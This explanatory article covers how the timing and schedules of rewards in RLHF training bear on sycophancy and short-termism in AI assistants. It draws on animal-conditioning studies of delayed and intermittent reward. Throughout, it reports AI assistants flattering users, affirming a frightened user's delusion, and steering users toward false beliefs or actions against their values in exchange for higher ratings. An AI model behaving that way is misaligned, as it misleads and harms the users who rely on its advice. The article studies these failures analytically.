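# How the timing and schedule of rewards affect sycophancy and short-termism in AI assistants

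## What is an assistant rewarded for, and when?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer requests instead of merely continuing them. Much of this further training uses rewards, which are numbers attached to replies. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies with high numbers more likely. For advice, the number usually reflects someone's opinion of the reply when they read it. Nobody knows yet whether the job, the diet or the apology will work out, and usually nobody checks later.

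Developers who train this way assume that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them later. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and link it to lost skills, weaker relationships and reduced agency. They synthesized earlier literature and made a proposal rather than running a training experiment, and they note that current training methods are not the only cause of these harms.

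### From comparisons to a score

The standard method for rewarding an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train the language model on example questions and answers until it responds in that format. Then they collect people's choices between two replies to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which can score any reply. Finally, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 10,000 examples to teach the format, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

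Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A reply that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. This loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The scores reflect truth and usefulness only to the extent that these influenced the rater's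 choices.

Because the score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, an assistant that chases it without restraint can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying. In simplified form, training maximises

average score − β × KL(assistant, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the starting model. A large β holds the assistant close to where it began. A small β leaves it freer to pursue the score.

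Training in 2026 involves many more stages than this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, and the reward depends on the result. DeepSeek's R1, for example, went through a long stage of this kind before a final stage that mixed checked problems with preference-based reward models. Developers also generate training data from written specifications of good behaviour. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback nonetheless remains central, and most preference datasets record short-term preferences. Rewards based on checked results require a checker, and none exists for tasks such as advising someone about a quarrel with their sister.

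### One reply or a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary for decisions that unfold over time, and Lambert introduces it with a thermostat. The state is the room's current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. An action does more than earn a reward, because it also changes the next state: heat now means a warmer room a minute later. The learner therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards, each shrunk according to its distance:

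return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, at γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. Researchers adopted a constant discount rate mainly for practical reasons. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) pointed out that nobody had shown that it is a suitable general model of human preferences. People's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and flatter later. Designers choose γ, and its value does not measure how much users care about the future.

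Standard RLHF simplifies this setup. The state is a prompt from a dataset, the action is the entire reply, and the episode ends there. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem with a horizon of 1, or a "contextual bandit". The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The player sees some context, pulls a lever and collects a payout, and one pull doesn't affect the next. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also notes that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent of one another.

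Setting the discount factor γ to 1, as RLHF programs usually do, does not make an assistant far-sighted, because γ applies only across the tokens (word fragments) of a single reply. The setting makes the algorithm treat those tokens as parts of one action, and nothing after the reply counts.

Including earlier messages in the prompt does not make this a many-step problem either. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn research, distinguishes static tests, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where the model's reply affects what the user writes next. In an interactive setting, a reply can be valuable for what it makes possible later. Lang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. It may do better to ask the user for details, but a rater comparing only that question with a direct answer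 can hardly tell, because the benefit appears two messages later.

Training over many steps can make it hard to determine which replies deserve credit. In the customer-service setting of *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward is nonzero only when a sale or a solved problem becomes apparent after a later customer message, so most replies receive no direct reward. Discounting, despite its drawbacks, can discourage needless delay. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) shrinks the reward as the conversation lengthens because an assistant could otherwise keep asking clarifying questions indefinitely.

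### The moment, the span and the horizon

"Long-term reward" can mean at least three things, and a training method can have one of them without the others.

A rater who scores advice on reading it has to guess the outcome, and this is called foresight feedback. A rater who has seen the outcome, real or simulated, gives hindsight feedback. Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found signs that the difference matters in more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They flagged conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgements or act against their own values. These conversations drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Approval was well below the baseline, however, where the transcript showed that the user had already acted against their values, for instance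 by sending a message the assistant had drafted. Where the user had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above the baseline. Part of the drop reflects how the cases were selected, since expressions of regret often helped to identify users who had acted, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern suggests that hindsight can correct a rating only if the person notices that something went wrong.

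A single judgement can also cover more behaviour. A per-turn rating covers one reply, while a conversation-level reward covers the whole conversation. But users can still give that reward before they know how the advice worked out. For example, a user might give a long, pleasant chat full marks on Friday and not act on its advice until Monday.

Or it can mean that the learner gives more weight to later rewards, through a higher γ or a longer horizon. How far ahead the learner looks is separate from how far ahead the person setting the reward looks, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this distinction. The learner is myopic, meaning that each action is credited only with its own immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0. The overseer sets that reward by estimating how useful the action will be later. The resulting behaviour can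 serve distant goals, but only those that the overseer foresaw.

Rewards also depend on the reinforcement schedule, the rule that decides which responses earn a reward at all. Users of real products rate few responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, compared with more than 10,000 cases of users repeating themselves.

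This scarcity doesn't apply during training, because the reward model scores every reply the assistant produces. It extends a sparse, self-selected set of human judgements to all of those replies and adds its own errors. Those errors can be biased in one direction. When Hong and colleagues asked 26 general-purpose models to predict users' reactions, all of them recognised liked replies far better than disliked ones. The most accurate model correctly identified 89% of the liked replies and 62% of the disliked ones.

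### Sycophancy and short-termism

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reviews several definitions, including a popular narrower one in which a model tends to match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. The broader definition also covers replies that contain no false statements. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts affirming the user as sycophantic when it displaces independent judgement or needed correction, but does not count politeness, warmth or honest agreement. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires knowing whether the user was right, a condition that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets because endorsing a correct claim is simply helpful. That paper also lists subtler forms of sycophancy, such as leaving out a relevant concern or matching the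 user's certainty.

Short-termism means choosing replies that score well now over replies that would serve the user better later. Writers often treat it as part of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, for example, quotes Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants who want to "make you short-term happy" whatever the long-term consequences. The two often occur together. *Position* (2026), which argues for training assistants towards users' well-being, cites reported conversations in which an assistant kept affirming a frightened user's delusion when mundane explanations would have served the user better.

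But correct, unflattering help can also leave a person worse off. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an assistant that could answer fraction problems correctly on request, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, against 74% for people who had worked unaided throughout. That comparison was flawed because the entry criterion may have kept weaker participants in the assisted group. A second experiment with a proper pretest found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. Assisted participants also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference was not statistically significant in the second. The sessions lasted only about a quarter of an hour, so they provide little evidence about months of use. *AI Assistants Overassist*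 (2026) describes a similar tension between solving the present problem and preparing for the next, but its students were language models, so it is weaker evidence about human learning.

An assistant can be sycophantic without being short-termist. For example, someone who writes poetry for private pleasure asks about a clumsy poem, and the assistant calls it masterly. The praise is inaccurate, but it affects no later outcome. Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as a single-step failure, meaning one undesired reply that earns a high reward, and say that their method cannot fix it. The problem is what the rating rewards, so it would remain even if the learner took into account rewards a hundred steps ahead.

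### Two replies, scored several ways

Suppose a user plans to resign before the contract for her new job arrives, and asks whether this is a bold move. If the assistant agrees and praises her nerve, she rates the reply 0.9, but the later result of following it is worth 0.2 to her. If the assistant advises her to wait for the signed contract, she rates the reply 0.6, and the later result of following it is worth 0.8.

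Per-turn rating favours agreement by 0.3, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means raters choose the agreeing reply 57% of the time. Optimisation can greatly amplify this slight preference. If the starting model were equally likely to give either reply, training it to the optimum with β = 0.1 would make the assistant agree 95% of the time.

If the later result counts as a reward one step away, discounted by γ, agreement is worth 0.9 + 0.2γ and correction is worth 0.6 + 0.8γ. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, and correction is worth more when γ is higher.

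| What the reward counts | Agreeing reply | Correcting reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on reading only | 0.9 | 0.6 | Agreement |
| Rating plus later result, γ = 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | Agreement |
| Rating plus later result, γ = 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.32 | Correction |
| Later result only, judged in hindsight | 0.2 | 0.8 | Correction |
| Rating plus an accurate forecast, γ = 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Correction |
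| Rating now and the same rating next time, γ = 0.9 | 1.71 | 1.14 | Agreement |

The threshold of 0.5 for γ assumes that the result arrives at the next step. If it arrives k steps later, γ^k must exceed 0.5. At γ = 0.9, correction still comes out ahead when the result is six steps away, but not when it is seven. A forecasting error can also make the reward favor agreement again, as when a rater expects the early resignation to be worth more than 0.5 but its true worth is 0.2.

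In the last row, the later reward is another rating rather than the result of the advice. If the user keeps rating agreement at 0.9 and correction at 0.6, agreement earns more total reward at every value of γ, and a longer horizon increases the difference.

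## What do experiments show about delayed and intermittent rewards in animals and people?

Psychologists have studied delayed and intermittent rewards mostly in hungry rats, mice and pigeons, using two procedures. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the animal earns the reward by doing something, such as pressing a lever. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal such as a tone precedes the reward, which arrives whatever the animal does. Results from Pavlovian experiments may not hold for operant ones, and results from either may not apply to training algorithms.

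### Pressing a lever for late food

Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave hungry rats two levers. Each press of the left lever produced one sugar pellet. The right lever did nothing and served as a check, because a rat that had merely become restless would press both. The pellet came immediately for some rats and 10 or 20 seconds after the press for others. Both levers stayed available during the wait, and no light or tone signaled that food was coming. Each rat had 14 half-hour sessions.

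Half the rats had brain lesions. The other 24 had sham surgery, eight at each delay, and their results show how delay affects normal rats. When food came later, they increased their lever pressing more slowly and levelled off at a lower rate. All the groups still learned to press the lever that produced food more than the one that did nothing. Cardinal and Cheung could not say why the final rate was lower. The rats may never have fully learned that pressing produced food, they may have valued late food less, or they may have formed a weaker habit.

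The programmed delay somewhat overstates the wait between a rat's latest press and its food. A rat that pressed again eight seconds into a ten-second delay got its first pellet two seconds after the second press. Experimenters can prevent this by restarting the delay at every press, but then some presses postpone food, which discourages the pressing they are trying to teach.

Rats can learn with longer delays than these. In *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths found that rats learned with delays of up to 32 seconds. At 64 seconds, they pressed no more than control rats whose food did not depend on pressing. According to Cardinal and Cheung, however, rats that had spent time in the chamber beforehand did learn at 64 seconds.

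Delay makes learning harder, but Lattal and Gleeson also found that animals can learn and maintain a response despite a long delay. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025) cites that result and reports a similar one. Rats had to lick a water spout 20 times, and food came 30 seconds after the twentieth lick. By the end of 15 sessions, they were licking about 40 times a minute, compared with about 10 for control rats that got food at the same times whether or not they licked.

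### What happens during the wait

One explanation is that a reward strengthens whatever the animal is doing when the reward arrives. If a rat presses a lever, sniffs a corner and starts to groom before the pellet drops, the grooming is closer in time to the food than the press was. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* (Johansen, Killeen and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a problem of allocating credit, which gets harder as the number of possible causes grows. Even if only two things could happen at each step, ten steps would allow 1,024 different sequences, and the animal has to find which part led to the reward.

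On this account, a delay does harm mainly because other events happen during it. Johansen and colleagues support this with an experiment in which five pigeons watched a rapid series of red and green flashes and then judged which colour had been more common. The latest flashes influenced the judgement most, and a flash had little influence once about six others had followed it. The number of intervening flashes mattered rather than the time that passed, since lengthening the pause between flashes from 75 to 425 milliseconds did not make the influence of earlier flashes fade faster. This was a memory task lasting seconds, and the pigeons had nothing to press during the series, so it bears only indirectly on lever pressing.

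Experiments with rats give more direct evidence that rewards strengthen behaviour they were never meant for. López-Tolsa and Pellón describe rats that received a pellet every two minutes regardless of what they did. Rats in this situation usually drink a lot just after eating, even when they are not short of water. When the experimenters made water available only in the last 30 seconds before the next pellet, the rats started drinking then instead. But not every act is equally likely to be strengthened. Staddon and Simmelhag found patterns common to all their pigeons when they repeated an experiment by B. F. Skinner, who had believed that food delivered at fixed intervals strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing.

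Animals can also link delayed food to their surroundings instead of their action, since the surroundings are still there when the food arrives. In *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Varga put rats in the chamber without a lever before each training session. This helped the rats learn to press the lever when food was delayed by 32 seconds, but giving them free food during the extra time reduced the benefit. Both results make sense if time in the chamber without food teaches rats that the chamber alone does not bring food.

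*Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* (Cheung and Cardinal, 2005) tested the same idea by damaging the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps an animal represent its surroundings. The damaged rats pressed less than controls when food was immediate, about as much when it was delayed by 10 seconds, and slightly more when it was delayed by 20 seconds, although the difference at 20 seconds was not significant on its own. Delay harmed their learning less, as the idea predicts. Cardinal and Cheung found the opposite effect in rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, which learned at least as well as controls when food was immediate and worse when it was delayed.

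People also learn less well from late rewards in some tasks. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, describes a motor-skill experiment in which people rewarded after one second kept improving. Those rewarded after six seconds improved quickly at first but soon stalled, finished at a lower level and retained less overnight. Cesarano notes, however, that delay does less harm when people have some idea of how the outcome comes about. Johansen and colleagues give the example of a child who remembers that doing homework earned a smile from the teacher last time. A rule put into words like this can connect an act to a much later result, despite other events in between, provided that the child remembers the rule and it is right.

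### Choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later

In many experiments on delay, people have nothing to learn. The experimenter tells them the amounts and the waiting times, and they choose. Their choices tend to show hyperbolic discounting, according to the behavioural research that Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, cite. The formula is

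V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what the reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. The exponential alternative is V = Aγ^D, with a constant γ applied once for each day of waiting.

Suppose k is 0.2 per day and someone can have 50 now or 100 in ten days. The 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 2), or about 33, so they take the 50. If both rewards are delayed by ten more days, the 50 is worth 50 / 3, or about 17, and the 100 is worth 100 / 5, or 20. The person now prefers to wait for the 100, although the amounts and the ten days between them haven't changed. The preference switches when the smaller reward is five days away and both options are worth 25.

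| Formula | When the 50 arrives | Value of 50 | Value of 100, ten days later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | Now | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | In ten days | 16.7 | 20 | 100 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Now | 50 | 34.9 | 50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | In ten days | 17.4 | 12.2 | 50 |

Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal at any value of γ. If the smaller reward is D days away, dividing the value of the larger by the value of the smaller gives

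100γ^(D+10) / 50γ^D = 2γ^10

and D has cancelled out. Someone whose γ is above about 0.933 always waits for the 100, and someone whose γ is below that always takes the 50, whether the choice concerns today or next year. Real people do reverse. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people who preferred the smaller, sooner reward switched to the larger one when the same question concerned a more distant date.

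Under exponential discounting, a delayed reward loses value at a constant proportional rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate is k / (1 + kD), which in this example starts at 20% a day and falls to about 7% after ten days and 4% after twenty. Moore and colleagues treat the rate as a hazard, meaning the risk that the reward falls through before it arrives. They also give Sozou's 1998 result that if the hazard is constant but unknown, and its possible values follow an exponential distribution, averaging over them yields exactly the hyperbola. Steep early discounting can therefore reflect doubt about whether the reward will come, not only impatience.

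Being willing to wait for a reward is different from being able to learn from a late one. In another of Cheung and Cardinal's experiments, rats chose between one pellet immediately and four pellets after a delay of up to a minute. Hippocampal damage made them much less willing to wait, though they still preferred four pellets when there was no delay. Yet the same kind of damage had made delay less harmful to learning. A person's k, estimated from choices about money, is therefore weak evidence of how well they would trace a bad month back to the advice that caused it.

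### Rewarding some responses and not others

Outside the laboratory, few actions pay off every time. The classic reinforcement schedules determine which ones do by counting either responses or time.

| Schedule | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses earns a reward | Every 20th press |
| Variable ratio | The required number changes around an average | After 5 presses, then 35, then 20 |
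| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time earns a reward | The first press after 60 seconds |
| Variable interval | The required time changes around an average | The first press after 20 seconds, then 100, then 60 |

Many recent experiments use random versions of the variable schedules. On a random ratio of 20, every press has a 5% chance of producing a reward. On a random interval of 60 seconds, a reward has a 1-in-60 chance of becoming available each second, and the next press collects it. Some waits are very long. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* (Jones, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) reports one run of 178 presses on a random ratio of 20, and one interval of 490 seconds on the 60-second schedule.

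Ratio schedules delay the reward for earlier presses even when food immediately follows the last one. If an animal must press 20 times for a pellet, the first press comes well before the food, so the animal has the same trouble linking the two as it would if a programmed wait followed a single press.

### Why do intermittent rewards make behaviour last?

When rewards stop, behaviour that earned them only some of the time often continues longer than behaviour that earned them every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) reviews several competing explanations.

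The simplest explanation for why animals persist longer after intermittent rewards is that an animal gives up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. An animal that was rewarded for every press misses ten expected rewards in ten unrewarded presses. An animal that was rewarded for one press in ten needs about a hundred unrewarded presses to miss as many, so it takes longer to detect that the rewards have stopped.

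Emotion plays a larger role in Amsel's frustration theory. An animal on a partial schedule is often frustrated by a missing reward and then rewarded on the next attempt, so it learns to keep going when frustrated. An animal that has always been rewarded has had no chance to learn this. In Capaldi's sequential theory, the memory of recent unrewarded attempts plays a similar role.

These theories do not easily explain experiments in which the same individual experiences both schedules. Kruse and Overmier trained rats with two sounds. One sound meant that pressing the correct lever always produced food, and the other meant that pressing a different lever produced food half the time. After the food stopped, the rats' correct choices persisted more for the sound that had signalled food half the time, which is the usual effect. Svartdal ran a comparable experiment with people, using coloured signals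 and a button-pressing task, and found that they kept responding longer to the signal that had been rewarded more often, the reverse of the usual effect.

Lowe and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether each signal had its own correct response. Kruse and Overmier's rats had learned to choose the lever that gave food only half the time when they expected that food might not come. When food stopped for good, both sounds aroused that expectation, and it drew the rats towards that lever, which was correct for only one of the sounds. In Svartdal's task the same response was correct for both signals, so the expectation could not pull people towards a different one. A computer model built on this idea reproduced both results, which shows that the explanation can work, but not that it describes what happens in rats or people.

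Persistence also depends on what disrupts the behaviour. Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, paid students to click a button, then raised the force required from about 1 newton to 70. More frequent rewards helped the behaviour survive the extra effort, but making a reward ten times larger did not. Few people took part (three in the first experiment and four in the later ones), but studies with other animals also tend to find that frequent reward makes behaviour harder to disrupt.

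These findings conflict less than they seem to. Costa and colleagues kept giving rewards but made the work harder, whereas in extinction the rewards stop and the learner has to notice. A long history of unrewarded attempts makes it difficult to notice that rewards have stopped, but it doesn't help the learner persist when the work gets harder. The popular rule that unpredictable rewards always produce the most persistent behaviour is therefore too broad.

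### Goals and habits

Schedules can also affect whether an animal's actions are goal-directed or habitual. An action is goal-directed if the animal performs it because it wants the result, and habitual if a familiar situation triggers it whether or not the animal wants the result. The standard test is to make the reward less attractive, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill beforehand, and see whether the rat presses the lever less, as it would if the action were goal-directed. Jones and colleagues cite many experiments in which ratio schedules favoured goal-directed action and interval schedules favoured habit.

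A rat's pressing rate affects how much food it gets more on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. A rat that slows from 40 presses a minute to 20 on a random ratio of 20 loses half its food, dropping from two pellets a minute to one. On a random interval of 60 seconds, the same rat loses only about 2%, because most of the wait for food doesn't depend on how fast it presses. This weak link between pressing and food is a plausible reason for behaviour to become less sensitive to its results.

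Jones and colleagues also expected habits to make rats more willing to endure punishment. They trained 120 rats to work for cocaine and 55 to work for food, on either an interval or a ratio schedule, and then gave a foot shock on a random third of trials for four days. Among rats working for cocaine, those on the interval schedule reduced their trials less than those on the ratio schedule. The same was true of female rats working for food, while males working for food resisted punishment on both schedules. When the fourth day was considered on its own, the difference in the cocaine groups was significant only for males. The results fit the idea that interval schedules encourage habits, but enduring a shock is not itself a test of habit.

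### Ten times fewer rewards in the same time

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that giving mice more rewards in an hour did not teach them more about what a tone meant. Thirsty mice, with their heads held in place, heard a quarter-second tone and shortly afterwards received a drop of sugar water. The procedure was Pavlovian, so the mice did not have to do anything to earn the drop. They showed that they had learned by licking after the tone and before the drop arrived.

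One group of 19 mice waited about 60 seconds between trials, and another group of 19 waited about 600. Both trained for roughly an hour a day, so the first group had 50 pairings of tone and sugar a day and the second had six. If every pairing taught the same amount, the second group would have needed ten times as long to learn.

Mice with long gaps between pairings of a tone and a reward showed learning after 8.8 pairings on average, and those with short gaps after 94. Both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training. The short-gap average leaves out two mice that never learned. At the fortieth pairing, the long-gap mice responded to 92% of tones and the short-gap mice to 29%. By the end of training, both groups licked at similar rates.

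Burke and colleagues also recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about rewards, in some of the mice. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 4 pairings when the gaps were long and 36 when they were short, in both cases before the mice began licking. Other groups learned after 176 pairings with 30-second gaps and after 17 with 300-second gaps. Across this range, the number of pairings needed was roughly inversely proportional to the length of the gap. The same pattern held for mice that heard a tone before a mild shock, where tripling the gap cut the pairings needed to a third.

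The rule did not hold at longer gaps. By that rule, mice with an hour between trials should have learned after 1.3 pairings, but they needed 3.6, which is still very few but took more than three hours of training.

Other explanations were possible, and Burke and colleagues tested several:

- The long-gap mice had fewer rewards per day, which might have kept each one fresh. But mice that had only six pairings a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per pairing as the original short-gap group. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the last pairing made no significant difference.
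- The long-gap mice also heard fewer sounds. Extra tones that never led to sugar, played about once a minute during the long gaps, did not slow learning.
- Rewards of any sort might have counted. Two helpings of chocolate milk in each long gap raised the number of pairings needed only to 12. If the milk had counted fully as a reward, the expected number was about 27. The gap that mattered was mostly the gap between rewards of the same kind.

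Leaving out some rewards separated the effect of the time between rewards from the effect of the time between tones. When sugar followed only half of the tones, still about a minute apart, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. They heard 87 tones, about as many as before, so learning took about as long. When sugar followed one tone in ten, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards. But partial reward weakened behaviour. Two of the ten mice in the 50% group never learned to lick at the tone, and the others ended up licking less than half as often as mice that had sugar every time.

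Burke and colleagues explain the rule by supposing that the mouse learns backwards from the reward. When sugar arrives, its brain updates an estimate of how often the tone comes before sugar, p(tone | sugar). Bayes' rule then turns this into the more useful forecast of how often sugar follows the tone:

p(sugar | tone) = p(tone | sugar) × p(sugar) / p(tone)

The sum makes sense only if every term is based on the same stretch of past experience. The estimate of p(tone | sugar) changes only when sugar arrives, so if sugar is ten times rarer, each update has to be ten times larger to cover the same stretch. In simulations, total learning time with this model stayed constant for gaps of 30 to 600 seconds. With two established models, including a version of the temporal-difference learning used in AI, it increased as the gaps grew. The successful model came from the same research group, and other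 explanations may turn out to work as well.

A later *Publisher Correction* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) realigned some plots of licking by one example mouse in the one-hour group. It changed none of the results.

For this kind of learning, the mice learned the same amount per hour whether rewards were frequent or spaced out, because they learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart. But they were learning to expect a reward, not choosing what to do, and an animal that must discover a useful action needs chances to try it. Burke and colleagues suggest that practising a skill still takes repetition, perhaps because it involves telling apart very similar sensations or movements.

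The experiment also doesn't show that late rewards work better, because sugar followed the tone after the same short interval in every group and only the time until the next trial varied. Austen and Sanderson (2019), in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, separated the effects of delay and rate by giving mice food while a signal was still on. This let them vary how soon the food came without changing how much the mice got per minute of signal, or vary the amount per minute without changing the delay. The mice responded more to signals that brought food sooner, and the amount per minute made no detectable difference.

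## Do these findings apply to a learning algorithm?

A rat whose food comes 20 seconds late has to connect it with a press that is already over. A system that trains a language model can keep the prompt, the reply and the reward in one record, whenever the reward arrives. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts the model directly towards rewarded replies, the update from such a record is

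change in the model's parameters = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the stored reply more likely

Clock time does not appear in the formula. A reward of 1 has the same effect whether it arrives immediately or after three weeks, provided that the model has not changed in the meantime. The time between rewards doesn't matter either. Burke and colleagues' mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were spaced further apart, but the algorithm won't do this unless someone programs it to.

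Late outcomes are still hard to attribute. Suppose someone changes jobs after a twenty-message conversation and is happy a year later. The record contains every message but does not show which one helped, or whether a friend's advice or a good manager made the difference. This resembles the problem of the rat that grooms between the press and the pellet, except that perfect memory does not solve it.

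The model will usually have changed, too. Many training systems have some machines write replies while others update the model, so a reply may come from a version several updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes a reply from the lag while the finished reply waits in a pool. A common correction weights each reply by how likely the current model is to give it, compared with the version that wrote it. If the old version gave a reply 20% of the time and the current one gives it 2%, the reply counts a tenth as much.

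Short lags do very little harm. *DORA* (2026), a paper on one such system, found that a reward model passed 58.9% of fresh responses and 55.6% of those one update old, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. The older responses were longer, and a long response is more likely to be out of date by the time the model finishes it. Longer lags do more harm. In *GAC* (2026), models trained with established methods for handling stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower on reasoning tests than models trained on fresh data when the lag was 16 updates, and training with a standard method collapsed at 32. The paper's own correction brought one model to 53.7%, compared with 53.8% with fresh data.

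Both papers concern rewards that are available soon after the reply. Advice about a job may take months to prove good or bad, and by then developers may have replaced the model that gave it. They could train a reward model on the old outcomes and use it to score new replies, but the reward model would have to predict outcomes for replies unlike those it learned from.

### Who reports back?

Users rate replies only intermittently, but reward during training is continuous because the reward model scores every reply. Those scores reflect any bias in who chose to rate. This problem arises mainly with feedback from a product's users, since paid raters judge whatever developers assign to them. It is worst when the kind of reply affects who responds. Suppose 100 people receive flattering advice, which works out for 50 of them, and another 100 receive candid advice, which works out for 70. If 20%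 of each group report back regardless of the outcome, the candid advice looks better. But if only 4% of the people for whom the flattering advice fails report back, because they are embarrassed or have stopped using the product, while everyone else still reports at 20%, the ranking reverses. The developer sees 10 successes and 2 failures for flattery, a success rate of 83%, against 14 successes and 6 failures for candour, or 70%. Collecting more reports with the same bias would not correct the ranking.

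### Does intermittent reward make a trained model persistent?

An animal's behaviour eventually fades when the rewards stop, but a released assistant's parameters normally stay fixed, so its trained behaviour does not fade, whatever reward schedule the developers used. The partial reinforcement extinction effect could appear only if training continued without the old rewards. A direct test would reward one copy of a model for every correct answer and another copy for half of them, then continue training both without those rewards and compare how long each kept answering correctly. A search for such a test on neural-network agents found none, though one may exist.

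Based on the formulas, the result would probably depend on the algorithm. In the simplest method above, a reward of 0 produces no update, so the behaviour would never extinguish under either schedule. Many methods subtract the expected reward from the actual reward. After continuous reward, the expected reward is 1, so a missing reward counts as −1. If the behaviour was rewarded only half the time, the expected reward is 0.5, so a missing reward counts as −0.5 and the behaviour would at first weaken more slowly. That would resemble the effect in animals, but nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

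Some simulations do reproduce the effect. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, a paper on conditioning, cites an artificial agent by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. A language model doesn't normally receive this information. The simulation by Lowe and colleagues was also a model of animal learning, built to explain existing psychological results.

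*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment on language models. It trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but if the lock has changed, only a hammer works. If 5% of locks have changed, one failure of the key raises the probability of a changed lock to 21%, a second raises it to 57%, and a third to 87%. Under the game's rules, switching to the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%, which happens after the second failure.

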